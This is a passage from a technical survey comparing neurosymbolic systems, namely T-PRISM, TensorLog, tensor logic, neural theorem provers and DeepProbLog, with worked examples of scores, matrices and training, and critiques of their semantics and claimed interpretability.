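DistMult simplifies a model in which each relation has a full matrix of N × N numbers. Yang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of that matrix, which for N = 100 cuts the numbers per relation from 10,000 to 100. In T-PRISM the whole model takes a few lines (the comments are additions):

```
index_list(v(_),[[i]]).          % every entity has a vector
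index_list(r(_),[[i]]).          % every relation has a vector
:- set_index_range(i,20).        % each vector has 20 entries

rel(S,R,O) :-
    tensor(v(S),[i]),            % vector of the subject
    tensor(v(O),[i]),            % vector of the object
    tensor(r(R),[i]).            % vector of the relation
```

The first two lines declare the vectors, with an underscore in place of any name, and the third sets their length. The rule's three conditions share the index i, so the einsum multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which is DistMult's formula.

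With vectors of two entries, a score is easy to compute by hand. Take s = (1, 2) for Paris, r = (0.5, 1) for "capital of" and o = (2, 0.5) for France:

```
rel(paris,capital_of,france)         the only rule
    tensor(v(paris),[i])             s = (1, 2)
    tensor(v(france),[i])            o = (2, 0.5)
    tensor(r(capital_of),[i])        r = (0.5, 1)

score  =  1×0.5×2 + 2×1×0.5  =  1 + 1  =  2
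```

This proof applies one rule once. The same rule also proves that Paris is the capital of Norway, because Norway has a vector too. If that vector is (2, −0.5), the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Every triple built from the entities and relations has a proof of this shape, whether the triple is true or false, so the proof shows only that the three vectors exist. France scores higher than Norway because of the second term of the sum, which comes from an unnamed dimension.

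The entries do not even have a fixed sign. Flipping the sign of the first entry in every entity's vector changes Paris to (−1, 2) and France to (−2, 0.5). The first term is still (−1) × 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and no score in the knowledge graph changes. Whether France's first entry is positive or negative is therefore an accident of training.

The formula also gives a triple the same score when its subject and object are swapped, so "France is the capital of Paris" scores 2 as well. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls it clearly unrealistic to treat all relations as symmetric in this way. In Prolog, `rel(paris,capital_of,france)` and `rel(france,capital_of,paris)` are different atoms, so the program appears to distinguish them even though their scores are equal.

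Rewriting the rule can change the result, too. A programmer might want to name an intermediate step and split the rule in two:

```
match(S,O) :- tensor(v(S),[i]), tensor(v(O),[i]).
rel(S,R,O) :- match(S,O), tensor(r(R),[i]).
```

The new version is logically equivalent to the old one, but `match(paris,france)` now sums over i by itself and yields 1×2 + 2×0.5 = 3. In the second rule i occurs only once, so it is not summed, and the result is the vector (1.5, 3) instead of the number 2. Changing which predicates the system tables altered the graph in PRISM but not the probability, whereas in T-PRISM a step that makes a proof more readable can change the answer.

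Explaining a score of this kind takes additional work. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) presents KGEPrisma, a method that explains a prediction using a small part of the knowledge graph. For the prediction that the virus behind Covid-19 enters a respiratory cell through the ACE2 receptor, the explanation includes the fact that the virus has a spike protein. The one-rule proof in T-PRISM cannot include such a fact. The learned numbers can still contain regularities that a person would recognise. Yang and colleagues multiplied relation embeddings to extract rules, such as that a person born in a city has the nationality of the city's country. They found better rules of this kind than AMIE, a leading system for mining rules from data. But a rule extracted afterwards summarises the learned relations, and no step of a DistMult proof applies it.

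### Scoring every candidate at once

The short program computes one score per query, which is slow when a system has to compare thousands of possible objects. Kojima and Sato therefore wrote a second version for large data:

```
index_list(v(_),[[i]]).          % a vector for each subject
index_list(v,[[o,i]]).           % one matrix for all objects
index_list(r(_),[[i]]).          % a vector for each relation
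:- set_index_range(i,256).       % 256 entries per vector
:- set_index_range(o,14951).     % 14,951 entities

rel(S,R,O) :-
    tensor(v(S),[i]),            % vector of the subject
    tensor(v,[o,i]),             % matrix with a row per object
    tensor(r(R),[i]).            % vector of the relation
```

The second line declares a matrix `v` with a row for each entity, and the fifth sets the number of rows. In the rule, this matrix replaces the vector of a single object. The repeated index i is summed over, which leaves only the lowercase o, so the result is a vector of 14,951 scores, one for each possible object. Computing it takes about 3.8 million products of three numbers, but Prolog does no more work than before.

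The capital O, which stands for the object in the conclusion, does not occur in any condition. Read as logic, the rule means that any subject has any relation to everything. Kojima and Sato explain that the search and the tensor equation do not use O, and that it serves as a label for the loss function, identifying which of the 14,951 scores belongs to the true object. The proofs for France and Norway now have the same leaves.

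The program also doesn't specify whether row o of the matrix `v` is the same vector as `v(S)` for the same entity, as it is in DistMult. Because `v` and `v(france)` are different names, they denote separate arrays under the tensorized semantics unless something outside the rule makes them share values. Kojima and Sato do not say whether their implementation does this. If the arrays are separate, each entity has one vector as a subject and another as an object, and the model is no longer symmetric. The program's ten lines therefore don't show whether the model can distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from its reverse.

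Training compares the score of a true triple with that of a false one, which the system makes by putting a random entity in place of the object. Yang and colleagues use this loss:

```
loss  =  max(0, f(false) − f(true) + 1)
```

The loss is zero once the true triple's score is ahead by at least 1. Suppose the random entity has the vector (1, 1). With the Paris and "capital of" vectors, its score is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, higher than France's 2, so the loss is 1.5. The slope of the score with respect to any object's vector is the entry-by-entry product s×r, which is (0.5, 2) here. A training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 times this slope to France's vector and subtracts it from the random entity's. If the other vectors stay fixed, France moves to (2.05, 0.7) with a score of 2.425, and the random entity moves to (0.95, 0.8) with a score of 2.075. France now ranks first, and the loss has dropped to 0.65.

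Kojima and Sato print the loss with the signs reversed, as max(0, f(true) − f(false) − 1). Minimising that expression would penalise the system whenever a true triple scored more than 1 above a false one. Since their system learned to rank true triples highly, this is probably a misprint. But the loss is outside the logic program, so if the code contained such an error, someone who examined only the rules and proofs could not detect it.

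### The experiment

Kojima and Sato trained the large-scale version on two standard datasets. FB15k comes from Freebase, a database of general facts, and has 592,213 triples about 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and has 151,442 triples about 40,943 entities and 18 relations. For each true triple, the system sampled 100 false ones. It processed 512 triples at a time for FB15k and 256 for WN18.

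Researchers test link prediction by hiding one entity of a known triple, ranking the candidates by score and noting the position of the right answer. The mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by that position, so right answers in first, second and fourth place give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. The other two measures are the share of tests in which the right answer ranks first and the share in which it ranks in the top ten. The table compares the results with those from the original DistMult work, which did not report the share ranked first.

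| | Kojima and Sato | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k, mean reciprocal rank | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| FB15k, first place | 42.2% | |
| FB15k, top ten | 75.9% | 57.7% |
| WN18, mean reciprocal rank | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| WN18, first place | 47.0% | |
| WN18, top ten | 86.0% | 94.2% |

T-PRISM did better on FB15k and worse on WN18, but the logic programming probably has little to do with either difference. Yang and colleagues used vectors of 100 entries and two false triples for each true one, while T-PRISM used 256 entries and 100 false triples. *Knowledge Base Completion* reports that other researchers improved DistMult's results on FB15k just by changing such settings. The tests may also differ, since Yang and colleagues predicted subjects as well as objects, while the T-PRISM program as printed scores only objects.

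Kojima and Sato wanted to show that a short declarative program could handle data of this size, not to beat other models. The program succeeded, with training taking less than five hours on one GPU, an Nvidia Tesla P40. They had already written DistMult in PRISM, building on the ranking methods that *Learning to rank in PRISM* (Kojima and Sato, 2018) brought to probabilistic logic programs, but that version could not handle either dataset. The 2019 result supports the claim about scale, though the model was simple even then. Kojima and Sato also describe their language as interpretable, but they measured only prediction and running time, and did not test whether the program or its proofs helped anyone understand a prediction.

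### When a least solution exists

When a program's explanation graph contains cycles, its tensor equations may have several solutions. Kojima and Sato use the least solution to define the program's semantics. They state that it exists because all coefficients are non-negative and all the equations have upper bounds, and they cite a proof in Sato's *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation* (2016).

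That proof is about a narrower case. Sato takes the two route rules and represents the edges as a matrix E of zeros and ones, with a one wherever there is an edge. The matrix P of paths must then satisfy

```
P  =  min(1, E + E P)
```

where the minimum applies to each entry and stops several routes from adding up to more than one. *Embedding Tarskian Semantics in Vector Spaces* (2017) notes that such an equation can have more than one solution and that the least one gives the true paths. For instance, if every place has an outgoing edge, a matrix full of ones also satisfies it, even if some places have no route between them.

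To use linear algebra, Sato removes the cap and multiplies the right-hand side by a small positive number ε instead:

```
P  =  ε (E + E P)        with  ε ≤ 1/(1 + d)
```

The number d is the largest number of edges that leave any one place, so ε is at most 1/3 for the route program. As in PRISM's cyclic graphs, repeated substitution from zero converges upward to the least solution, because E has no negative entries and ε is small enough to keep every value at or below 1. Sato then replaces every positive entry with 1, since it only matters which entries are above zero.

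T-PRISM's equations contain neither the cap nor ε, and the exact sizes are the answer. Suppose the route program gains an edge from b back to a with weight w. The equations for the scores A of `path(a,c)` and B of `path(b,c)` are

```
A = 0.5 + 0.9 B
B = 0.8 + w A           so   A = 1.22 + 0.9 w A
```

With w = 0.5, A is 1.22/0.55 ≈ 2.22, and repeated substitution from zero increases towards this value. With w = 2, each lap multiplies the contribution by 1.8, so the sum over all laps grows without limit. The equation still has the solution A = −1.525, but the total cannot be negative when every proof has a positive weight. The coefficients in this example are all non-negative, but they have no upper bound.

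The other half of the argument, that the values can only rise, fails when a weight is negative. With w = −1, the solution is A ≈ 0.64, but repeatedly substituting into the last equation gives 1.22, 0.12, 1.11, and so on. The values still converge, but they swing above and below the solution. Gradient descent can easily give embeddings negative entries, and operators that turn larger inputs into smaller outputs can cause the same problem.

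None of this affects the DistMult results, because both programs have graphs without cycles, so each query has exactly one value whatever the signs of the numbers. The gap matters for recursive programs over data with loops, where a programmer would have to restrict the weights to ensure that the value exists.

### Where numbers meet the logic

Kojima and Sato call their approach an equation-level interface between logic and continuous numbers. They contrast it with the predicate-level interface of DeepProbLog, a language in which special predicates get their probabilities from neural networks. For example, a network might assign a probability of 0.9 to the fact that an image shows a seven. The proof then uses this fact like any other uncertain fact, and the network's internal numbers play no further part in the logic.

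In T-PRISM, arrays are part of the equations. The T-PRISM paper criticizes the predicate-level design because the program's constants and predicates cannot have their own vectors in the neural network. DistMult needs such vectors, for example one for France and one for "capital of". The drawback of T-PRISM's approach is that some leaves are no longer statements that can be checked. A person can look at an image and decide whether it shows a seven, but the leaf `tensor(v(france),[i])` does not state anything that could be true or false. Even a named conclusion can have a value that is hard to interpret as a degree of truth, such as the vector of 14,951 scores.

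A programmer can still write T-PRISM rules in which the learned numbers attach to facts that people can check. *tprism*, the documentation for the current T-PRISM software, lists the addition of handwritten digits among the supported models, along with knowledge graphs, simple neural networks and PRISM-like programs. So the languages differ in what they allow, and how readable a program is depends on how its author writes it.

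Since 2019, the software has moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and its code is available with PRISM's. Kojima has continued the work in a Japanese project on connecting machine learning with symbolic reasoning. Sugiyama (2023), in *記号推論に接続する機械学習*, the project's annual report, describes adding a technique called many-body approximation to T-PRISM. The technique treats a tensor as a probability model and breaks it into simpler parts in a way meant to be stable and interpretable. Sugiyama (2024) reported that Kojima's group had completed a trial implementation and turned the fast GPU code into a library. The technique addresses the arrays, which the proofs don't explain, but in 2023 the researchers were still working out what its parts mean in logic.

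## Computing rules as matrix and tensor operations without listing proofs

T-PRISM searches for proofs and then does arithmetic on them. Other systems store each relation as a matrix and apply a rule to all places at once by multiplying matrices, so they never search for proofs or list them.

### Relations as matrices

Without their weights, the three edges of the route program give a small version of Sato's 0/1 matrix E, with rows for starting places and columns for destinations. Multiplying E by itself finds the routes of two edges:

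```
         a  b  c              a  b  c                  a  b  c
E =   a  0  1  1     E² =  a  0  0  1     E + E² =  a  0  1  2
      b  0  0  1           b  0  0  0               b  0  0  1
      c  0  0  0           c  0  0  0               c  0  0  0
```

The 1 in E² comes from the edges a to b and b to c. The 2 in E + E² is the number of proofs of `path(a,c)`, one direct and one through b. E³ contains only zeros because no route has three edges.

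To get the least model, the system applies a threshold that turns every positive entry into 1, so the 2 becomes a 1 and the count is lost. Recursion makes the threshold necessary because the counts would grow in every round in a graph with a loop, whereas a matrix of zeros and ones eventually stops changing. The same computation gives T-PRISM's score of 1.22 if it skips the threshold and uses the edge weights instead of ones.

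In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) used this method to find all ancestors in a family tree of 1,972 people from the Bible. They started from a matrix of 1,727 parent-child facts and extended every line of descent by one generation per round. After 74 rounds nothing changed, and the matrix held 33,945 ancestor relationships. They checked that the result included every parent, that another round would add nothing, and that nobody was their own ancestor. These checks can catch many errors, but they don't show the line of descent behind a particular entry.

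### Solving for every path at once

Sato replaced the repeated rounds with a single calculation. He solved his equation for paths, P = ε(E + EP) with a small positive ε, by inverting a matrix, as PRISM does for cyclic graphs:

```
P  =  (I − εE)⁻¹ εE
```

Each route of k edges adds εᵏ to the entry for its endpoints. In the route program with ε = 1/3, the entry for `path(a,c)` is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. This sum has one term for each of the two proofs, but the last step of the method turns every positive entry into 1.

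Loops cause no difficulty, because one matrix inversion adds up all the laps. Sato's example has four places, with edges from the first to the second, the second to the third, the third back to the first, and the fourth to the first. With ε = 1/2, the entry for paths from the first place to the second is 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/128 + ... = 4/7, since each extra lap adds three edges.

The inversion takes time proportional to N³ for N places, which is also the worst case for tabled search on the path rules. The matrix method has an advantage on rules with more variables. Sato's example defines two people as being in the same generation if they are the same person or have children of the same generation. That rule has four variables, so tabled search can take time proportional to N⁴, while the matrix method still takes time proportional to N³.

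Sato timed both programs on random graphs with 1,000 places and compared the matrix method with four symbolic systems. The table gives average times in seconds for the matrix method and the fastest symbolic system in each case.

| Share of possible edges present | Paths: matrix | Paths: fastest symbolic | Same generation: matrix | Same generation: fastest symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.096 | under 0.001 | 8.5 | 0.001 |
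| 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.003 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.117 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 16.3 | 10.5 | over an hour |

The matrix method takes almost the same time however many edges there are, because it processes the zeros too. Symbolic systems do work only for facts that exist, so they are faster on sparse data. Many knowledge graphs are sparse. In FB15k, for example, a relation has on average about 440 facts for 14,951 entities. The matrix method can still handle fairly large networks. On one with 23,166 nodes and 91,500 edges, repeated multiplication took almost five hours, and inversion took a little over eight minutes on the same desktop computer. The result contained 93.6 million connected pairs but no derivation for any of them.

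The method accepts a limited class of programs. Every predicate must have two arguments, the conditions of a rule must form a chain, and at most one condition may be recursive. Suppose a programmer writes the step rule in another way:

```
path(X,Z) :- path(X,Y), path(Y,Z).
```

The least model stays the same, but the equation becomes P = ε(E + PP), in which the unknown P is multiplied by itself. The same problem arises in PRISM with grammars in which a symbol splits into two copies of itself. Iteration still works, but Sato knew of no ready-made method for solving such equations directly at the sizes he needed.

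### Following one question through the matrices

Computing every path is wasteful when someone wants to know only where they can get from a. Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2017), in *TensorLog*, described a system that starts from a question of this kind and pushes a vector through the matrices. TensorLog compiles each type of question into a function that TensorFlow can run and train. For `path(a,X)` with the original weights, the computation goes like this:

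```
                       a     b     c
start at a             1     0     0
after one edge         0     0.9   0.5
after two edges        0     0     0.72
sum over one and two   0     0.9   1.22
```

Each row after the first, up to the sum, is the previous row multiplied by the weight matrix. An entry is the total weight of all the ways to reach that place, so the last row contains a weighted count of proofs. TensorLog then divides by the total, 2.12, to get a probability distribution over the answers, with 0.42 for b and 0.58 for c.

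TensorLog's 0.58 is c's share of the weight among all the answers, not the probability that a path from a to c exists, which is 0.86 in ProbLog. If the program gained an edge of weight 1 from a to a fourth place with no exits, c's share would fall to 0.39, although the routes to c would be unchanged. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the question is who Joe's father is, and the answers are Harry and Fred with 0.5 each. This could mean that Joe's paternity is uncertain or that he has two fathers. They suggest passing each answer's weight through its own smooth threshold, which would let both answers score highly.

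TensorLog counts weighted proofs because ProbLog's kind of probability is much more expensive to compute. Cohen and colleagues point out that it is #P-hard even for the single rule `p(X,Y) :- q(X,Z), r(Z,Y)`. This means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, a task for which nobody knows a fast general method. Counting weighted proofs can be just as hard, so TensorLog restricts its programs further. Predicates have one or two arguments, and the conditions of a rule must not form a loop through shared variables. The following rule, for round trips of three edges, breaks that condition:

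```
tour(X) :- edge(X,Y), edge(Y,Z), edge(Z,X).
```

The system needs only one running total for each place along a chain, but for a round trip it would also have to store where each route began. For programs without recursion that respect the restriction, running time grows only in proportion to the size of the program and its data.

TensorLog allows recursion up to a fixed depth and returns zeros beyond it. A route that is too long therefore gets the same answer as one that doesn't exist, and only someone who knows the depth limit can tell them apart.

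The training also keeps all weights positive by adjusting a hidden number x and using ln(1 + eˣ) as the weight. This rules out the negative weights that can cause problems in T-PRISM's recursive equations. Weights can still exceed 1, and Cohen and colleagues give a sensible example in which the fact that two actors appeared together could be weighted by the number of films they made together.

TensorLog answered path questions on a 16-by-16 grid, with routes of up to ten steps, in about 2 milliseconds, while ProbLog2 took 100 to 120 seconds. Cohen and colleagues call the comparison partly unfair because ProbLog2 supports a much richer language. The two systems also computed different quantities.

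They then trained the edge weights so that the best-scoring destination from each cell would be the nearest corner. Accuracy on the small grid reached 99.9%. On a grid of 24 by 24 cells with routes of up to 18 steps, it was 2.4% with a simple optimizer and 0% with TensorFlow's. The rules were the same and the correct routes were still reachable, but gradient descent failed to find useful weights in such a deep computation.

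In a more practical test, TensorLog answered questions about films, such as who acted in *Wise Guys*, using a database of over 420,000 facts. It answered 95.0% correctly, compared with 93.9% for the better of two earlier neural systems. It learned weights for how strongly each word in a question indicates each type of question. Unlike the entries of a DistMult vector, these weights belong to statements that a person can judge, such as that the word "directed" signals a question about directors.

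### One construct for rules and networks

Domingos proposes a language, called tensor logic, whose only construct is the tensor equation. The right-hand side multiplies tensors and sums over every index that doesn't appear on the left, and it can end with a nonlinear function. The two path rules become one line, and a layer of a neural network has the same form:

```
Path[x,z] = step(Edge[x,z] + Edge[x,y] Path[y,z])
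X[i,j]    = sig(W[i,j,k] X[i-1,k])
```

In the first line, `step` is the threshold, and the equation sums over y because y does not appear on the left. In the second, i numbers the layers, j and k number the units within them, W holds the learned weights, and `sig` is the sigmoid, a smooth version of the threshold. Domingos also writes a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in about a dozen equations. So a program in tensor logic is not always as readable as the route rules, and can be as opaque as a language model.

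Forward and backward chaining, the two ways of running a logic program, both work with tensor equations. In forward chaining, the system executes the equations in turn and repeats until it can compute nothing new or meets a stopping condition. In backward chaining, each equation acts as a function. The query calls the equation for its tensor, which calls the equations for the tensors it depends on. Anything with neither data nor an equation is treated as zero.

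Training is simple to describe because there is only one kind of statement. Leaving the nonlinear function aside, the derivative of a product with respect to one of its tensors is the product of the others. For the route through b, the derivative with respect to Edge[a,b] is Path[b,c]. The derivatives therefore form another tensor logic program. But the step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so gradient descent can't learn through it. A program that learns this way needs a smooth function instead, such as the sigmoid.

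Like Sato's method and TensorLog, tensor logic covers Datalog, which has no function symbols. Domingos notes that Prolog's functions would require more machinery. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) adds that a tensor has a fixed number of rows, so it cannot take in an object that was unknown when its size was set, whereas a Prolog programmer can add a place to the route program by writing one more fact.

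### Relations stored as sums of embeddings

A full matrix for one relation among 14,951 entities has over 223 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Domingos proposes compressing relations by giving every object a vector and storing each relation as a sum.

The simplest case is a set. Each object gets a random vector of length 1 with D entries, and the system represents a set as the sum of its members' vectors. To test whether an object belongs to the set, the system takes the dot product of the object's vector with this sum, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. A vector's dot product with itself is 1, and with an unrelated random vector it is close to 0, so the result is about 1 for members and about 0 for everything else. A threshold at ½ separates them. Domingos gives the standard deviation of the error as √(N/D), where N is the size of the set.

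For a set of 100 of FB15k's 14,951 entities, using 10,000 dimensions gives a standard deviation of √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The threshold is then five standard deviations away, so a mistake is very unlikely even over all the entities. With 2,500 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 0.6% of tests go wrong. That would admit about 92 false members, almost as many as the set has real ones.

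A relation works similarly. For every fact, the system multiplies each entry of the first object's vector by each entry of the second's, which gives a D × D matrix, and adds up these matrices. To ask about a pair, it computes the dot products of the pair with every stored fact, all in one einsum. Suppose the vectors for a, b and c have dot products a·b = 0.1, b·c = −0.2 and a·c = 0.05. Asking about the edge from a to c gives

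```
stored fact       contribution
edge(a,b)         (a·a) × (b·c)  =  1 × (−0.2)  =  −0.2
edge(b,c)         (b·a) × (c·c)  =  0.1 × 1     =   0.1
edge(a,c)         (a·a) × (c·c)  =  1 × 1       =   1
total                                               0.9
```

The total is close to 1, as it should be. Asking about an edge from c to a, which doesn't exist, gives −0.0025. The errors come mainly from facts that share an object with the question.

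Rules can then operate on the compressed relations. Small errors may accumulate over many steps, so Domingos suggests occasionally recovering the full relation, applying the threshold and compressing it again.

### Borrowed conclusions and temperature

Random vectors make every pair of objects about equally unrelated. Learned vectors can place similar objects close together, which Domingos considers the most interesting case. Suppose a fourth place, d, has a vector whose dot product with b's is 0.8. A query for an edge from a to d then returns about 0.8, even though the program contains no such edge, because `edge(a,b)` contributes 1 × 0.8. Domingos says that similar objects "borrow" inferences from each other. This can be useful if the data are incomplete and d really is much like b, but it can also indicate a road that doesn't exist.

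A parameter called the temperature is meant to control the borrowing. Domingos passes the result x of each equation through a sigmoid with temperature T:

```
σ(x,T)  =  1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))
```

High temperatures allow weaker similarities to count, which makes the reasoning more analogical. At T = 0, Domingos writes, the reasoning becomes purely deductive. Each rule can have its own temperature, so a mathematical truth could have T = 0 while a rule that gathers weak evidence has a higher value. (In a language model, temperature means something else: how randomly the model picks its next word.)

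On this basis Domingos calls the reasoning "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature". The formula does not support that claim for learned vectors. As T approaches zero, the sigmoid becomes a step at x = 0, so any positive number becomes 1. At T = 0.01, a similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.99995. Domingos may have intended a step at ½, as in the test for set membership. That would remove the weak similarities, but the borrowed edge from a to d, which scores 0.8, would round up to 1, and the program would treat an invented edge as certain.

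Rocha and colleagues state that this gap closes when the vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the dot product of any two different vectors is zero. Under this condition, they say, tensor logic at zero temperature is exactly equivalent to Datalog, because facts about one object cannot affect another through overlap between their vectors. But a space of D dimensions has room for at most D such vectors, so 14,951 entities would need at least 14,951 dimensions, and the compression would be lost. Nearly orthogonal vectors need fewer dimensions but bring back a small chance of error. Embeddings that support useful analogies have to be much further from orthogonal.

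Even exact deduction guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the program. If the program lists a road that doesn't exist, the system will derive routes along it. A rule at T = 0 can also take input from a rule at a higher temperature, and its conclusions are then no more certain than that input.

### What an extracted tensor contains

Domingos's argument for transparency is that a user can extract the inferred tensors at any point. This is valuable for a named relation such as `Path`. A reader can turn its tensor back into a table with a row and a column for each place, and check whether the system has concluded that a route from a to c exists. A user can extract the hidden layers of a transformer just as easily, but their entries have no names to look up.

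The thresholded matrix of paths records conclusions without their derivations. Deleting the edge from a to c in the route program leaves the matrix unchanged, because the route through b still supports the 1 at (a,c). A reader of the matrix cannot tell whether that conclusion rests on one route or two, or which edges it needs. Finding out requires a further search through the facts and rules. Saving the matrix after each round helps a little, since the round in which an entry first appears gives the length of the shortest route.

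Borrowing makes the problem worse because many partly similar objects can each contribute a little to one entry. An extracted entry of 0.8 for an edge from a to d doesn't show that the conclusion came from b. To see which contributions mattered, a reader would have to compute them separately, as in the table of stored facts above.

Domingos reports no experiments, so the claims about reliability and transparency rest on the equations. Three experiments by Shah and Zadrozny provide some of the missing evidence. The one on a family tree confirms that the method works on exact 0/1 matrices. In another, they trained a model on 245 facts linking capitals to countries and 245 linking countries to regions. By multiplying the two learned relation matrices, the model could then identify a capital's continent, although it was trained on no facts linking capitals to continents.

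The largest test used FB15k-237, a knowledge graph with 14,541 entities, and stored each relation as a sum of embeddings with 256 dimensions, as Domingos proposes. The mean reciprocal rank on ordinary link prediction was 0.31. To test two-step reasoning, Shah and Zadrozny removed direct facts between pairs of entities that were also connected through a third. They then multiplied the matrices of the two connecting relations and ranked the candidates, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.33. The benchmark supplied the two relations for each question, so the system didn't have to discover a rule. Because only the direct facts had been removed, multiplying exact matrices could generally have traced the connection without any learning. The score therefore mainly measures how well the compressed relations preserve such connections. A system that always ranked the right answer third would also score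 0.33, so the result is far from reliable deduction. None of the three experiments tests whether people understand the system's conclusions better.

### Proofs with approximate matches

Systems that build proofs can also use similarity. Neural theorem provers, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in 2016, work backward from a query as Prolog does, but they give every symbol a vector and compare vectors instead of requiring names to be identical. The match score is 1 if the vectors are the same and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Since the scores change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the vectors so that proofs of true statements score higher.

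Suppose the route program has lost its direct edge from a to c, and the connection from a to b appears in the data as `road(a,b)` instead of `edge(a,b)`. Prolog would find no path from a to c. If the vectors for `road` and `edge` are close, a neural theorem prover can still find a proof:

```
path(a,c)                      step rule
    edge(a,b) ≈ road(a,b)      match 0.9
    path(b,c)                  direct rule
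        edge(b,c)              fact, match 1
```

This proof establishes less than an ordinary one because it shows only that a path from a to c exists if a road can count as an edge. The program contains no such rule, so the approximate match adds it as a premise. The only support for this premise is that training placed the vectors for "road" and "edge" near each other. A match between two places, such as b and d, would instead add the premise that whatever holds for one also holds for the other.

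The proof at least shows where a road is treated as an edge, so a reader can object that some roads are closed to traffic and reject the conclusion. Tensor logic adds the same kind of similarity into a sum, where a reader can't see it separately. The 0.9 is not the probability that a road is an edge, and the vectors don't explain it. Words that occur in similar facts can end up with similar vectors even when exchanging them would be a mistake, as with "husband" and "wife".

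Distance is also symmetric, while many relationships between concepts go only one way. Every motorway is a road, but not every road is a motorway, and an explicit rule would specify that direction. If the vectors for the two concepts are close enough for motorway facts to prove statements about roads, then road facts can prove statements about motorways with the same score.

Approximate matching also makes the search harder. Prolog abandons a branch as soon as two names differ, which eliminates most possibilities early. When every name matches every other to some degree, almost any branch can produce a proof, even if its score is very low. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2017 that published experiments with the approach had used only very small datasets.

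### The dispute over tensor logic's novelty

In 2026 Domingos submitted a version of the tensor logic paper to the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence. An anonymous reviewer wrote that none of its claims "appear to be novel" and criticized it for overlooking earlier work. The journal, with Pasquale Minervini as editor, rejected the manuscript. The journal's later list of decisions includes no new version under that title, and Domingos does not appear to have published a reply.

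The reviewer named several precursors. Dyna, a 2005 language by Eisner and colleagues, expresses weighted logic programs as equations. Provenance semirings, from 2007, let the same Datalog program return truth values, counts or other quantities, depending on the operations chosen for "and" and "or". Other researchers had long compiled logic programs into sums and products and run them on GPUs with einsum. The reviewer also listed TensorLog, which turns Datalog rules into trainable matrix operations, and neural theorem provers, which reason by similarity between embeddings. The reviewer said an AI system had compiled the detailed list, so the descriptions need checking against the original works.

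The charge largely holds for TensorLog. In 2017 Cohen and colleagues already stored relations as matrices, computed rules as products of those matrices, and trained the result by gradient descent. Sato's work, which is not on the reviewer's list, turned recursive Datalog programs into matrix equations a year earlier. Sato credits a 1989 article by Ceri and colleagues with essentially the same round-by-round method. Neither version of Domingos's text discusses TensorLog, Sato's equations or neural theorem provers.

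Tensor logic is broader than these systems in some respects. TensorLog and Sato's method accept relations with at most two arguments, while a tensor equation can have any number of indices, and the same notation covers transformers and probabilistic models. Domingos also credits Smolensky's 1990 work for the method of storing facts as products of vectors. The new part is mostly the proposal to use one notation as a complete programming language.

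The earlier work also addresses problems that the proposal leaves open. The reviewer points to Datalog°, a version of Datalog that defines what recursive equations mean when their values are not just true and false. Without a threshold, a loop with large enough weights makes scores grow without limit, as in T-PRISM. Forward chaining in tensor logic would then run until it met a stopping condition, and the score would depend on when it stopped.

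## Neural networks as sources of facts, and exact probability circuits

The scores that T-PRISM, TensorLog and tensor logic compute need not be probabilities. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) computes probabilities as ProbLog defines them, treating each uncertain fact as the flip of a biased coin, and lets neural networks set the bias of some coins. It adds only one construct to ProbLog, the neural predicate, and keeps ProbLog's logic and most of its way of computing probabilities.

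### Facts from a neural network

The standard example is the addition of two handwritten digits. The input consists of two images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the answer is a number from 0 to 18. The program has two lines:

```
nn(m_digit,[Image],Digit,[0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image,Digit).
addition(A,B,Sum) :- digit(A,M), digit(B,N), Sum is M+N.
```

In the first line, `m_digit` names a network, and the list contains the possible values of `Digit`. A call to the network replaces the number that a ProbLog fact has before the double colon. For each image, the network returns ten probabilities that add up to one, and exactly one of the ten facts is true, as with the outcomes of a PRISM die. The second line is ordinary Prolog, in which `is` does arithmetic.

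Suppose `img1` shows a zero, `img2` shows a one, and the query is `addition(img1,img2,1)`. DeepProbLog first grounds the program, which means that it replaces the variables in the rules by particular values. Filling in every combination of two digits and a sum would give 1,900 versions of the addition rule. DeepProbLog instead searches backward from the query and keeps only the two versions that can prove it. It then runs the network on both images. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) use these values as an illustration:

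```
0.8 :: digit(img1,0);  0.1 :: digit(img1,1).
0.2 :: digit(img2,0);  0.6 :: digit(img2,1).

addition(img1,img2,1) :- digit(img1,0), digit(img2,1).   % 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
addition(img1,img2,1) :- digit(img1,1), digit(img2,0).   % 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
```

A semicolon separates mutually exclusive outcomes. The network assigns the remaining probability, 0.1 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, to the digits from 2 to 9, which cannot occur in a sum of 1. An image cannot show both a zero and a one, so the two proofs are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added, giving 0.50.

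A person can check the leaves of these proofs by looking at the images, but the probability 0.8 is harder to check. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as each "treating the other as a black box". The logic receives the 0.8 without any record of the pen strokes that led to it. The proof therefore shows how the sum follows from the digits, but not how the network got the digits from the pixels.

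### Learning digits from sums

The training data contain pairs of images with their sums and no labels for single images. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the program gives to the correct sum. In the example P is 0.50, and its slope with respect to each output of the network is the probability of the digit needed to complete the sum:

| Output | Slope of P |
|---|---|
| `digit(img1,0)` | 0.6 |
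| `digit(img1,1)` | 0.2 |
| `digit(img2,0)` | 0.1 |
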